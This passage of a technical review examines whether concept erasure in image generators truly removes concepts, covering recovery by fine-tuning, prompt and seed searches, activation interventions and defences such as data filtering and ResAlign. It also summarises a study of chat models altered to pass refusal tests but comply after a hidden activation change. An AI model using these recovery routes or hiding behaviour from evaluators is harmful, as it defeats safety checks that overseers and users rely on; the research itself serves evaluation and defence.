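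Researchers have run such controls on image classifiers, which are small enough to retrain. Siddiqui's standard is that an unlearned network that relearns the forgotten examples should do no better on them than a network learning them for the first time. The unlearned networks failed this test badly, but only on atypical examples. On typical ones they performed much like the control, because a network can recognise an ordinary photograph of an airliner without having seen that particular photograph. Concepts may well follow the same pattern, in which case recovering an unusual face would be more informative than recovering an object made of common parts.

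Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, found that a control can recover surprisingly far with no pictures. They made classifiers forget one class, such as horses, and then tried to restore it. They generated random vectors of the length that the network's last layer receives and had that layer label them. They used the vectors it labelled most confidently as examples of the remaining classes, relabelled the least confident ones as the forgotten class, and retrained only the last layer.

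The table gives the average percentage of the forgotten class that each network recognised afterwards, on three standard picture sets with 10, 100 and 200 classes. Every network had averaged below 9 percent beforehand. Finetune only continues training on the remaining classes. SCRUB pushes the network's answers on the forgotten class away from the original network's answers, and Bad Teacher makes the network imitate an incompetent one on that class.

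| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never-trained control | 32.7 | 46.7 | 39.4 |
| Finetune | 32.0 | 33.5 | 37.8 |
| SCRUB | 33.2 | 75.0 | 35.8 |
| SalUn | 80.9 | 35.7 | 22.8 |
| Bad Teacher | 96.2 | 97.1 | 44.2 |

The control had never been trained on the class, and recovery used no pictures, but it still recognised a third to nearly half of the pictures of that class. It also lost three to eight points of accuracy on the other classes. Features that a network learns from other animals probably already group pictures of horses together, so the last layer only has to label the group. Finetune's 32 percent on CIFAR-10 is therefore not clear evidence of residue. Only Bad Teacher and SalUn score clearly above the control on that dataset, and SalUn falls below it on the other two.

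Dehghani and colleagues also report each method's largest lead over the control on any single class. Finetune leads by that measure on CIFAR-10, even though its average recovery is slightly below the control's. The largest of ten differences will often be positive by chance, so the averages are a safer guide. The control's recovery also depends on the test, and when they made a CIFAR-100 network forget five classes at once, the control recovered none of them.

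A generator's control would probably recover less, because a generator has to produce an image while a classifier only has to choose a label. But few people would have guessed that a classifier could do so well with random vectors, so guesses about what a generator could not have learned deserve the same caution.

No published study appears to have compared an erased image generator with a control model never trained on the erased concept. One reason is that it is hard to decide what to leave out of the control's training data. Siddiqui points out that the training data responsible for a topic or an ability is harder to identify in full than a list of particular examples. For example, windmills appear in the background of landscapes whose captions never mention them. The computing time required is another reason, but perhaps a smaller one than it seems. Ren and colleagues trained their photograph-only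 model in 11,432 A100 GPU-hours, compared with 150,000 for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

Their model is the closest thing to a control for artistic styles, but they compared it with the unerased Stable Diffusion. A follow-up could train the photograph-only model and an erased copy of Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the same paintings and record how quickly each learns. Because the two models differ in their text encoders and amount of training data, a small gap would mean little, but a tenfold gap would be hard to explain unless traces of the styles remained in the erased copy.

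### Whether the concept remains and whether a user can get it

People who call an erasure reversible may mean that the concept is still in the weights or that a user can easily restore it. Researchers running recovery experiments often treat these as one finding, but a model can retain nothing of a concept and still learn it in minutes. By the head-start definition, removal is complete when the edited model needs as much training as the control to learn the concept. If the control needs only twenty minutes and twenty pictures, complete removal delays a user by twenty minutes.

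Ren and colleagues had hoped to show that artists could choose whether a model learns from them, but they conclude that if a few pictures are enough to copy a style, keeping the art out of the training data may not protect it. A painter gains little from proof that a model has lost her style if anyone can add it back with pictures from her website.

For someone who wants the concept and has pictures of it, residue does little more than save some effort. It matters far more when the user has no pictures, as may happen with a private person's face, because a model with residue might produce the face after training on pictures of other people.

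Residue also largely determines whether erased content returns by accident. A furniture shop that fine-tunes a model on pictures of its own sofas is not trying to recover anything, and its pictures contain nothing that could teach the model a celebrity's face. If an erased celebrity then appears in the shop's advertisements, the face was almost certainly still in the model.

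## What it would take to verify removal

Suppose a developer announces that its model can no longer draw windmills. Nobody can check this claim until the developer specifies what counts as a windmill, which prompts the claim covers, and whether it still applies if users change the weights. Without those details, two careful testers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

### The parts of a checkable claim

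A removal claim needs a definition of the concept, which is harder to write than it sounds. In *A Concept is More Than a Word*, Pham (2026) argues that a single keyword is a poor way to identify a visual concept, because people can describe the concept in many ways and it often overlaps with others. Anyone claiming to have removed windmills should therefore state whether the claim covers post mills, wind turbines and toy windmills.

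Verifying removal also requires a detector, usually an image classifier with a stated cut-off score, and an estimate of the detector's errors. If the detector misses half of all windmills, the true rate is twice the measured one. If it wrongly flags one picture in 200, it will report windmills in about five of every 1,000 pictures, even from a model that was never trained on images of windmills.

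Verification also depends on the prompts and seeds used in testing. A seed is a number that determines the random noise used to generate an image, so the same prompt and seed normally give the same result. Testing only one seed per prompt provides little evidence of what a user would get by running the prompt again with a different seed.

Anyone claiming removal from an open-weight model must also specify which weight changes the claim covers and what outside material a user may use, such as pictures of windmills or a classifier. No erasure can survive if the user may use the unerased reference model, since they can copy the old weights back without any training.

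The number of queries matters as much as the kind of change. *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Mansi, Marzari and Leofante, 2026) showed this for automated prompt searches on three models adapted to stop producing explicit images. With 100 queries, the searches never succeeded, so a tester who stopped there would have reported complete removal in all three models. With 10,000, the average success rate was 8 percent against ESD, 65 percent against UCE and 60 percent against a third method, TraSCE, and it was still rising.

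Finally, the claim needs a tolerated rate and a comparison model. For windmills, the complete list might look like this:

| Part of the claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Concept and detector | Buildings with wind-driven sails, recognised by a named classifier at a stated cut-off |
| Prompts and seeds | 1,000 prompts drawn at random from a published list, each with a new seed |
| Weight changes | Any fine-tuning or adapter, without the original model |
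| Budget | 50 pictures of windmills and one hour on one graphics card |
| Tolerated rate | 1 percent of pictures |
| Comparison model | The same design, trained on the same data without windmills |

### One way to write the definition

The following formulation combines these parts. It is a proposal made here, not a standard from the literature. Write r(θ) for the rate at which a model with weights θ draws the concept on the stated prompts and seeds. As before, K(θ, q) is the cost of getting from weights θ to pictures of quality q. Verified removal then requires two things:

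r(θ_edited + Δ) ≤ e, for every weight change Δ that costs no more than B

K(θ_edited, q) ≥ 0.9 · K(θ_never, q)

The conditions require that no change within budget B raises the rate above e, and that recovery takes about as much effort as it does for the never-trained control. The 0.9 is one way to define "about as much", and a stricter claim could use 0.95. The first condition also covers ordinary use, where the model isn't changed at all.

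An edited model can meet one condition and fail the other. Suppose the budget is one hour of training. If the control needs 100 hours to learn windmills and the edited model needs ten, the edited model meets the first condition but fails the second. Its earlier training still saves 90 hours, though a user with only one hour can't exploit that. If both models need twenty minutes, the edited model meets the second condition but fails the first. In that case, an edit could meet the first condition only by making the model harder to train than one that had never seen a windmill.

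### What a clean sample proves

Start with the easiest part, the rate for an unchanged model. If each picture has probability p of showing a windmill, then 1,000 independent pictures show none with probability (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. To get the usual 95 percent upper bound, set this equal to 0.05 and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

The 0.3 percent quoted earlier allows about 30 windmills in every 10,000 pictures. Someone with a copy of the model can easily generate another 1,000 pictures, and at that rate would have a 95 percent chance of at least one windmill.

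If none of the pictures shows a windmill, the upper bound on the rate is about 3 divided by the number of pictures. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 pictures without a windmill, and showing it is below one in a million takes about 3 million. One windmill in 1,000 pictures raises the bound from 0.30 to 0.47 percent.

The calculation assumes that the pictures are independent draws from the prompts in the claim. A tester who uses 50 prompts with 20 seeds each also gets 1,000 pictures, but learns about only 50 prompts. If none of the 50 produces a windmill, up to 5.8 percent of the prompts on the full list could still fail the same test. The bound doesn't cover prompts that aren't on the list, such as prompts in Dutch.

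It also covers only one set of weights. Suppose a tester fine-tunes the model in 100 different ways, generates 1,000 pictures from each version and never sees a windmill. For all 100 bounds to hold together with 95 percent confidence, each has to rise to about 0.76 percent. That is still low, but it applies only to those 100 versions. A rank-one update to one matrix of the size discussed earlier has 1,088 numbers, and trying just two values for each would give more than 10³²⁷ combinations.

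A search over weight changes can therefore refute the first condition by finding one successful change within the budget, but it can't prove the condition, because an untried change might still succeed. For example, UCE's object erasures mostly survived fine-tuning on other objects but not fine-tuning on pictures of the erased objects.

The second condition has the same weakness. K is the least effort needed to restore what the edit removed, but an experiment measures only the effort needed with the methods someone tried. If an edited model and a control take equally long with one training method, they might still differ with a better one. A good test would run several methods on both models and compare the lowest effort for each.

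### Noise worked out from a picture

Since nobody can try every weight change, researchers have looked for other signs that a concept is still there. In one approach, from *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, researchers compress a photograph of a church into a latent, then run the erased model's denoising process in reverse to find a starting noise. They run the model forward from that noise to check whether the church comes back. They also check whether a random draw could plausibly produce that noise.

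They applied this to nine erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with six concepts that included churches, parachutes and tench. On average, the erased models reproduced the pictures with a typical error of about 6 percent of the brightness range or less. The researchers then measured how far the noise lay from ordinary random noise and divided this by the same distance for unrelated photographs. A ratio near 1 means that the erased concept is no harder to reach than anything else. The paper's invented example of successful erasure has a ratio of 43. The highest ratio they measured was 2.49, for parachutes erased with ESD, and many of the erased models scored about the same as the unedited one.

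The researchers compared the erased models only with the unedited one, so their results don't directly show whether a model that had never seen a church would do any better. They also define memory as the ability to generate a picture, whether that ability comes from training on the concept or from general skill, so a model never trained on churches could "remember" them too.

The method probably does register unfamiliar pictures, at least to some extent. In a test with a shuffled photograph, the model reproduced the jumble badly, with a typical error of about 18 percent. The noise behind the jumble was only slightly less typical than the noise behind the intact church, scoring about 23,900 against 23,100 on a scale where higher means less likely. However, a church is much more familiar than a jumble to a model that knows houses. Reproduction also depends on how much fine detail a picture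 has. Churches and Van Gogh paintings were reproduced less accurately than parachutes, which the researchers attribute to bricks and brushstrokes rather than to better erasure.

The finding that each picture has many starting points is even weaker evidence of memory. To find these points, the researchers began with unrelated photographs and adjusted each one's latent until the decoder turned it into the target picture. The different latents then led back to different noise. The variety therefore comes largely from the decoder, which can turn many latents into nearly the same picture. Erasure doesn't change the decoder, so a never-trained model with the same decoder should also have many starting points for any picture it can reproduce.

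Inversion could still help in comparing an erased model with a control. If the erased model reproduced churches much better than the control did, and both reproduced other buildings equally well, the difference would be evidence of residue.

### Noise drawn at random

Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026), in *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, ran a much simpler test, changing only the seed. They generated one picture for each of 200 prompts that tend to produce nudity, using the benchmark's fixed seed. Then they generated 20 more for each prompt with other seeds, 4,000 in total, and counted how many a detector flagged.

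The last column of the table gives the percentage of pictures from other seeds that failed, counting only prompts that had passed with the fixed seed. The Forget-Me-Not method weakens attention from the image to the erased word.

| Model | Failures with the fixed seed (%) | Failures with 20 seeds (%) | Failures after a first pass (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 84.5 | 85.2 | 70 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 76.0 | 81.1 | 55 |
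| UCE | 35.5 | 33.5 | 25 |
| MACE | 30.5 | 30.9 | 22 |
| Receler | 19.5 | 17.3 | 12 |
| ESD | 14.0 | 12.8 | 7 |
| SalUn | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1 |

Komaei Koma and colleagues conclude that tests with a fixed seed create an illusion of safety. This is true of individual prompts. With UCE, prompts that had produced an acceptable picture failed a quarter of the time with other seeds. But the first two columns are nearly the same, so one seed per prompt gave a good estimate of the overall rate. The illusion arises only if someone treats a single acceptable picture as proof that a prompt is safe. Even 20 acceptable pictures from one prompt are compatible with that prompt failing 14 percent of the time.

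This test is fairer than inversion because the tester supplies only a prompt and random numbers. If an erased model fails, its developer can't claim that the test introduced the concept. A model that was never trained on images of windmills should pass the test for windmills, unless the detector makes a mistake or the model happens to combine a tower and some beams into a windmill.

Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it, because the test covers only ordinary use. SalUn did best on it, but was one of the methods that failed to keep golf balls erased after the model was fine-tuned on other objects.

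### Features inside the network

Another approach is to look at the activations, the numbers that pass between the network's layers as it makes a picture. A single activation rarely corresponds to anything a person would recognise. Researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. One feature might respond to fur and another to spoked wheels.

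Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, trained such dictionaries on Stable Diffusion 1.4 before erasure. They gave the original and erased models pairs of prompts that differed in one word, such as "cat" and "dog", and looked for features whose response to the cat had weakened after the edit. They then added the missing response back to the erased model's activations as it generated new scenes, in the amounts measured in the original, without changing the prompts or weights. As a control, they added equally strong responses on randomly chosen features.

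The researchers tried 13 concepts with six erasure methods, and 67 of the 78 combinations produced enough usable pictures to test. For cats erased with UCE, the detector recognised a cat in 76 percent of the pictures, compared with none for the random features. Objects and nudity met their standard for recovery in 26 of 28 combinations. Artistic styles and copyrighted characters or logos met it in only 14 of 39, which included none of the combinations tested for Van Gogh.

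These figures are probably too high. Shi and colleagues tried two ways of choosing where to intervene for each combination and reported the better result, and they reused some test scenes. They call this part of the study exploratory. When they fixed the procedure in advance and repeated the cat test on new pictures, the detector recognised a cat in 7 of 48 (15 percent), compared with none for random features. Three people who judged a sample of pictures accepted 10 of 20 as cats in the right scene, compared with 1 of 20 for the random control. The detector also accepted some pictures with cat fur but no cat. In a small test on a FLUX model with English springers erased, the intervention succeeded in 11 of 48 pictures and random features in 8, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

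Comparing these results with a never-trained model is difficult because two networks trained separately don't arrange their activations in the same way. A direction that represents "cat" in one would have no particular meaning in the other. A control would therefore pass this audit even if it could draw cats, so passing would be weak evidence that it couldn't.

A failure shows that the erased model's later layers still respond to the original model's signal for a cat. This is expected for UCE, which leaves most of those layers unchanged. It is more informative for ESD-u, which changes everything except the cross-attention layers. Bicycles came back in all of the ESD-u model's pictures and trucks in 79 percent, but cats in only 10 percent and fire hydrants in 18 percent. The intervention also adds information, because it could produce the concept even when the prompt didn't ask for it. Shi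 and colleagues acknowledge that their audit doesn't establish how much the erased model retained.

*Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that comparing an erased model with its public original can reveal which concepts the developer erased. The comparison is evidence that the model was edited, not that it can still generate the concept, since even a perfect removal would change the weights. It can't be applied to a model never trained on the concept, which has no earlier version. The finding also raises a privacy problem for verification. A checkable claim has to name the concept, and a private person who asked a developer to erase their face may not want their name on a public list. Keeping the list secret may not protect them if the original model is public.

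### When the outputs agree and the weights don't

All of these signs are indirect, and a study of language models suggests that even many tests of ordinary outputs would not make up for that. Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026), in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, took three small open-weight chat models that refuse most harmful requests. They trained an altered version of each to keep refusing as the original did, but to comply once someone made a small, fixed change to its activations at one layer.

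The table compares each original with its altered version. The last row gives the average number of training steps on harmful examples before the model complied with 80 percent of harmful requests.

| Test | Gemma, original / altered | Llama, original / altered | Qwen, original / altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complied with direct harmful requests (%) | 0 / 0 | 2 / 0 | 13 / 5 |
| Complied after a targeted change to activations (%) | 3 / 54 | 9 / 86 | 48 / 82 |
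| Training steps to 80 percent compliance | 10 / 5 | 16.7 / 5 | 25 / 5 |

On direct requests, the altered models looked at least as safe as the originals. A classifier that read the models' activations without changing them couldn't distinguish the altered models from the originals. Tests with disguised requests did find differences, but not in a consistent direction. The altered Llama model complied more often than its original, while the altered Gemma model complied less often. Further training distinguished the altered model from the original in all three pairs. Jiang and colleagues measured compliance only every five steps, so the altered models' refusals may have broken down sooner than the table suggests.

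They built these models to prove that such a case is possible. Of the four released models they examined with ordinary safety training, only one responded significantly more to a targeted change than to a random one, and the effect was modest. The study therefore shows that passing output tests can't rule out this behavior, not that erased image models behave this way. A developer under pressure to pass a published test also has a reason to train for it. The original models aren't never-trained controls and also gave way within 25 steps, so the study measures how much worse the altered models are than the originals, not how far any of them is from real removal.

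### Retraining and certificates

The most convincing way to remove a concept is to discard the model and train a new one without the data, which researchers call exact retraining. The excluded pictures had no influence on the new weights, so there is no residue to look for. For concept erasure, the retrained model is the same as the never-trained control, as long as the developer excluded the right pictures.

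Exact retraining is a standard for removing the influence of data, which doesn't always remove the concept. A model retrained without unicorn images may still draw a unicorn by combining horses and horns. The edited weights also don't need to match the retrained ones, because training involves chance and two runs on the same data end with different weights. A fair comparison needs several retrained models as controls. If three controls take 1,800, 2,000 and 2,300 steps to learn windmills, an edited model that takes 1,900 is within the normal range. Compared with only the last control, it would need 17 percent fewer steps, which could be mistaken for a sign that some of the concept remained.

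Training a large model several times for one comparison is expensive, and an outsider has to trust the developer's account of what went into each run. A mathematical guarantee would avoid both problems. Certified unlearning, a line of research on deleting individual training examples, aims at one. In its usual form, it requires that for every set S of possible weights

P(edited weights in S) ≤ e^ε · P(retrained weights in S) + δ

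and that the same holds with the two sides swapped. (Here e is the mathematical constant 2.718, not the tolerated rate.) When ε and δ are small, nobody can reliably tell whether a set of weights came from the edit or from retraining.

This guarantee would be very useful for open-weight models because it would cover later fine-tuning without anyone having to test it. Fine-tuning starts from the weights, so if two sets of weights are nearly indistinguishable, the results of fine-tuning them are too. For example, if ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, a recovery procedure that succeeds on 2 percent of retrained models could succeed on at most 2.3 percent of edited ones. A low enough ε and δ would establish the second condition above for every training method at once. Like every other guarantee, this one fails if the user also has the original model.

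The early proofs rely on assumptions such as an error surface with a single lowest point, which large neural networks don't have. Mansi and colleagues say nobody has applied certificates of this kind to text-to-image models. They add that such a certificate covers the removal of data and doesn't establish whether a user can still produce the concept.

Their own certificate addresses that question for a model whose weights stay fixed. They start with the text vector for a prompt such as "windmill" and consider all the vectors within a certain distance of it, along directions related to the concept. An exact guarantee for this region is out of reach, since it would require checking infinitely many vectors and noise patterns with a perfect detector. They settle for a statistical one:

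P(true rate ≤ B̂ + ε) ≥ 1 − δ

B̂ is an upper bound calculated from a sample, ε is now a margin of error, and 1 − δ is the confidence level. To get the sample, a search program looks for nearby vectors that still carry the concept. One classifier confirms that they do, and another checks the finished pictures. The reasoning is the same as for 1,000 clean pictures, but the inputs are better chosen and the bound allows for both classifiers' mistakes.

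Across six erasure methods, the certified bounds exceeded the usual attack success rates by an average of 16.2 percent. Mansi and colleagues take this as a sign of substantial hidden risk. Part of the gap may reflect such risk, because their search reaches inputs that a list of prompts misses. But an upper bound is nearly always higher than the estimate it comes from. For example, a sample with no windmills gives an estimate of zero and a bound of 0.3 percent, a gap due entirely to uncertainty. A model never trained on the concept would also get a bound above zero, because both classifiers make mistakes, and it would help to know how large that bound would be.

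The paper also describes the bound as holding uniformly over the region, which seems too strong because it defines the true rate as an average over vectors drawn from the region. If 0.1 percent of those vectors fell in a small pocket where the model always produced a windmill, the pocket would add only 0.1 percentage points to the rate, but a user who found it could produce a windmill every time.

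No published certificate appears to cover changes to the weights of a large image model. Randomised smoothing, which Mansi and colleagues mention as a source of guarantees for image classifiers, could be adapted to weights, but the guarantee would hold only while noise is added to them, and someone who has downloaded a generator can leave the noise out. In the classifier version, the developer adds random noise to each input many times and uses the most common answer. One can prove that this answer won't change if an attacker alters the input slightly, and the attacker can't remove the noise when the classifier runs on a company's server. With noise on a generator's weights, the same mathematics would limit how much any small weight change could raise the average rate of windmills over the noisy copies.

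## Defences that go beyond suppression

A non-suppressive defence doesn't rely on blocking access to an ability left in the weights. A developer can try to build one by never teaching the model the concept, or by erasing the concept so thoroughly that later training gains nothing from what the model once knew. Either way, the defence needs tamper resistance, meaning it survives deliberate or accidental changes to the weights. It should also leave the model useful for everything else.

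A defence can produce very few unwanted pictures and still only suppress the model's ability to make them. In *OrthoEraser*, Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that a detector flagged exposed body parts 646 times in Stable Diffusion 1.4's pictures and 5 times with their method. Ordinary pictures matched their captions almost exactly as well as before. But the method subtracts a direction from the network's activations while the network makes each picture, so anyone who runs the model on their own computer can leave out the subtraction and get the original ability back.

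### Never learning the concept

The most direct defence is to filter pictures of the concept out of the training data. If the filter misses nothing, the resulting model has never been trained on the concept, so it meets the head-start definition of removal.

Stability AI used an automatic detector to remove adult content from the training pictures for Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022. Users soon complained that the new model drew people badly, and many stayed with version 1.5. Within weeks Stability AI released version 2.1, explaining that the filter had been too cautious and had removed many ordinary pictures of people. The company reduced the problem by training 2.0 further on data from a looser filter, which restored some of what the first filter had taken out. A user can also train a finished model on content that its developer filtered out, and can do so with fewer resources.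 Pan, Gao and colleagues, in *Leveraging Catastrophic Forgetting to Develop Safe Diffusion Models against Malicious Finetuning*, warn that malicious fine-tuning can make models produce harmful pictures even after their developers have cleaned the data.

The problem with Stability AI's filter is general, because unwanted pictures are usually a tiny part of a huge collection. Suppose a billion training pictures include 100,000 with a windmill, and a detector finds 99 percent of those but wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the rest. The filter removes 99,000 windmill pictures and about 5 million others, roughly fifty for every windmill picture, and still misses 1,000 windmill pictures. A stricter cut-off would catch more of these but also remove more harmless pictures.

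A model learns much less from a thousand windmills scattered among a billion pictures than from a thousand in a fine-tuning set. But the windmills left after filtering aren't a random sample, because a detector is most likely to miss those that are small, partly hidden or far in the background. The captions of those pictures probably don't mention them, so the model could learn something of the shape without learning the word. Its ordinary output would then suggest that it had learned nothing about windmills, yet a user who fine-tuned it would only have to supply the name and some detail.

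Filtering a concept out of the training data also leaves its parts in place. A model trained without images of windmills has still been trained on images of stone towers, wooden lattices and propellers, and a careful description might get it to combine them. Filtering therefore works best for concepts that can't be inferred from permitted parts, such as a particular person's face.

### Evidence from language models

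The best evidence for filtering training data comes from language models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without certain biology facts. These facts are harmless in themselves but related to biological weapons, and stood in for more dangerous knowledge. Each model had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

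Their filter flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a technical word list. In the stricter version, they removed every flagged document, which amounted to 8.42 percent of the main training set and 9.36 percent of a smaller, more specialised set used at the end of training. In the milder version, a classifier checked the flagged documents in the smaller set and cleared nearly half of them, so they removed only 4.96 percent of that set. Filtering used less than 1 percent as much computation as training.

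O'Brien and colleagues tested what the models knew with a public set of multiple-choice questions, but found that always picking the longest answer would score 46 percent. Their unfiltered model scored about 50 percent, so they built harder versions of the test. In one, the model had to rate each answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models did no better than chance. On tests of general knowledge and common sense, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one.

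O'Brien and colleagues then trained the models on the missing subject, using up to 300 million tokens over 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best existing safeguards. One of those safeguards was circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal response to unwanted text. Further training on unrelated Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models.

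The filtered models were never trained on the subject, so they provide the controls that research on image generators lacks. Models with circuit breaking relearned the subject much faster than these controls learned it, and even Wikipedia articles helped them relearn it. This strongly suggests that circuit breaking had only suppressed the knowledge.

The work by O'Brien and colleagues doesn't show that filtered models are safe from a determined user. They say that 10,000 training steps isn't very much, and that someone who can run a hundred can probably run thousands. They expect good training material to be harder to get, since the benchmark and the documents behind it reportedly cost more than $200,000 to produce. Their filtered models also answered well when given a passage that contained the answer. Circuit breaking helped with this weakness, and models with both defences did best overall,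 but none of them withstood further training combined with a helpful passage.

### Why pictures may be different

An image generator can learn something new from far less material than a language model needs. O'Brien and colleagues used 24,453 documents to try to teach their language models the missing subject, and the models still resisted learning it. Ren and colleagues found that about 22 paintings per artist were enough to teach artists' styles to a generator trained only on photographs. Filtering can make a concept only as hard to recover as it is to teach to a model that was never trained on it, and many visual concepts can be taught with very little material.

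How well filtering works also depends on the kind of content. Other researchers had filtered toxic text out of training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to prompt into producing toxic text than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model can get only from a small set of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness. Visual concepts range from a private person's face, which resembles a precise fact, through objects such as windmills, to a gloomy mood, which is more like a tendency. A model can pick up a gloomy mood from pictures of almost anything, so no filter could remove it without removing a large part of the collection.

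Filtering training data may protect image generators better than language models when users supply the missing material themselves. Many generators accept a reference picture along with the prompt, much as a language model can be given a passage to read. When Ren and colleagues tested a method that copies a style without training, the photograph-only model did less than half as well as Stable Diffusion, so filtering gave some protection. O'Brien and colleagues' language models, in contrast, used what they read quite easily. This is thin evidence, though, because the image result comes from one method tested on artistic styles, and all the models in *Deep Ignorance* handled only text. Nobody can yet say how their results would change for a large image generator.

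### Strengthening an erasure without touching its neighbours

Filtering doesn't help with a model that has already learned the concept. Aladawi and colleagues use a method called projected gradient unlearning, which trains such a model for about six more minutes after the concept has been erased, to make the erasure last.

The developer first chooses concepts that look like the erased one. For a golf ball, these include a ping-pong ball, a pearl, a marble and an egg. A program runs the model on prompts for these lookalikes and records the numbers that enter each layer. It then builds a set of protected directions by adding the main directions in which those inputs lie, one at a time, until they account for a chosen share of the total, such as 70 percent.

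Next, the program continues the erasure training. At each step it calculates the usual change to a layer's weights, G, but makes only the part of the change that lies outside the protected directions:

change = G − G·P

P is the matrix that picks out the part of an input inside the protected directions. If an input r lies entirely inside them, then P·r = r, so the change does not affect the layer's response to r. The model therefore handles pearls and marbles much as it did before.

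The two-by-two matrix shows the effect. "Windmill" has the vector (1, 0), and a change that targets only that word uses the row (1, 0). If "barn", with the vector (0.6, 0.8), is the protected direction, removing the part along it leaves (0.64, −0.48), which is 0.64 times the row (1, −0.75) from the UCE example. The method therefore moves an erasure towards the form UCE calculates directly.

There is good reason to expect some protection from this, because fine-tuning changes a layer only along the inputs that the training pictures produce. If a user trains on pictures of things that resemble marbles and pearls, most of the changes stay inside the protected directions and don't disturb the strengthened erasure. But pictures of golf balls produce inputs outside those directions, so training on them can reverse the erasure.

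Aladawi and colleagues go further and say that their method guarantees later fine-tuning can't undo the erasure. It can't guarantee this, because the projection applies only to the developer's own training. A user who downloads the model can train it with ordinary software and change the weights in any direction.

They tested the defence with George and colleagues' revival test, using its 30 percent threshold. The table gives the highest recognition rate and the stage, out of ten, at which the concept returned, where available.

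| Erasure | Stage of return, undefended | Stage of return, defended | Highest rate, undefended (%) | Highest rate, defended (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u, Van Gogh | 6 | none | 71.4 | 28.6 |
| ESD-u, golf ball | 1 | 4 | 75.0 | 40.0 |
| ESD-x, golf ball | 4 | 4 | 55.0 | – |
| ESD-x, Van Gogh | none | none | 19 | 14 |
| UCE, Van Gogh | none | none | 24 | 14 |
| Receler, Van Gogh | none | none | 0 | 0 |
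| Receler, golf ball | none | none | 20 | 25 |

The result for Van Gogh under ESD-u is the best of these, and Aladawi and colleagues call it complete protection. The proportion of pictures that counted as Van Gogh fell from 71.4 to 28.6 percent, which is still more than a quarter and only 1.4 points below the threshold. The result also depended on how many directions the developer protected. Protecting 50 or 70 percent of them kept the style from returning, but with 30 or 90 percent it came back at the eighth stage. The researchers chose the best percentage using the same test that they used to report success, so the defence might do worse on a new style.

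For golf balls, the defence delayed the return from 50 pictures to about 200. When Aladawi and colleagues protected other sports balls instead of the white, round lookalikes, the golf ball returned at the second stage. With ESD-x, no setting changed when the golf ball returned. The simpler reading is that the defence had no effect with that method, though Aladawi and colleagues interpret the result as a limit built into how ESD-x works. UCE had failed to erase golf balls, and the rate reached 95 percent with or without the defence.

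The small improvement for UCE on Van Gogh is hard to attribute to the method. For UCE and Receler, the extra training uses the ordinary loss on the lookalike concepts. Most of the changes this training would make lie in the directions the projection removes, so the training has little effect.

Projected gradient unlearning can clearly slow accidental recovery for some erasures. The tests don't show whether it removes anything, because none of them used pictures of golf balls or paintings by Van Gogh. The mathematics gives no reason to think it would hold up against such images.

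### Rehearsing the fine-tuning in advance

A developer can also imitate what users will do and train the model to withstand it. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, do this with a method they call ResAlign. In simplified notation, it minimises

loss = B(θ) + α·R(θ) + β·[B(θ_FT) − B(θ)]

B(θ) measures how well a model with weights θ can still reproduce the unwanted content, and R(θ) measures how far its other predictions have moved from the original model's. Earlier erasure methods use only these two terms. The new term, in brackets, measures how much of the unwanted ability returns after a simulated round of fine-tuning, which changes the weights to θ_FT.

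To reduce that term, the program has to know how a change in the starting weights would affect the weights at the end of fine-tuning. Tracing this through every training step takes too much memory. Li and colleagues assume instead that fine-tuning finds weights θ′ that fit the user's data while staying near the start:

θ_FT ≈ the θ′ that minimises L(θ′) + ½‖θ′ − θ‖²

L is the error on the user's data. For a single weight with error 0.125·(θ′ − m)², where m is the value the data favour, setting the slope to zero gives θ_FT = 0.8·θ + 0.2·m. If the developer moves the starting weight by 1, the finished weight moves by 0.8. The program finds this number through repeated corrections, which here give 1, 0.75, 0.8125, 0.797 and 0.801.

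If the user's data pulled forty times as hard, the same formula would give θ_FT = 0.09·θ + 0.91·m, and the developer's choice of starting point would hardly matter. The repeated corrections would also not converge. ResAlign therefore works best when fine-tuning pulls only weakly on the weights in question, and less well when someone trains on the erased concept itself, which pulls hard on those weights.

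Li and colleagues repeat the simulation with different data, training methods and lengths of training, so that the model resists more than one kind of fine-tuning. They target sexually explicit content. The table gives the percentage of images that a detector flagged before and after fine-tuning on two harmless datasets, along with the FID, where lower is better. SafeGen and AdvUnlearn are other erasure methods, and the two LCFDSD versions come from Pan and colleagues, who try to separate harmful from harmless content inside the model.

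| Model | Before | After DreamBench++ | After DiffusionDB | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, unedited | 36.0 | – | – | 16.9 |
| ESD | 6.8 | 16.6 | 22.1 | 16.9 |
| SafeGen | 12.0 | 31.5 | 33.4 | 17.1 |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.8 | 10.4 | 29.8 | 18.3 |
| LCFDSD-NG | 7.9 | 22.4 | 24.7 | 47.2 |
| LCFDSD-LT | 18.3 | 24.7 | 28.3 | 31.7 |
| ResAlign | 0.1 | 1.9 | 6.9 | 18.2 |

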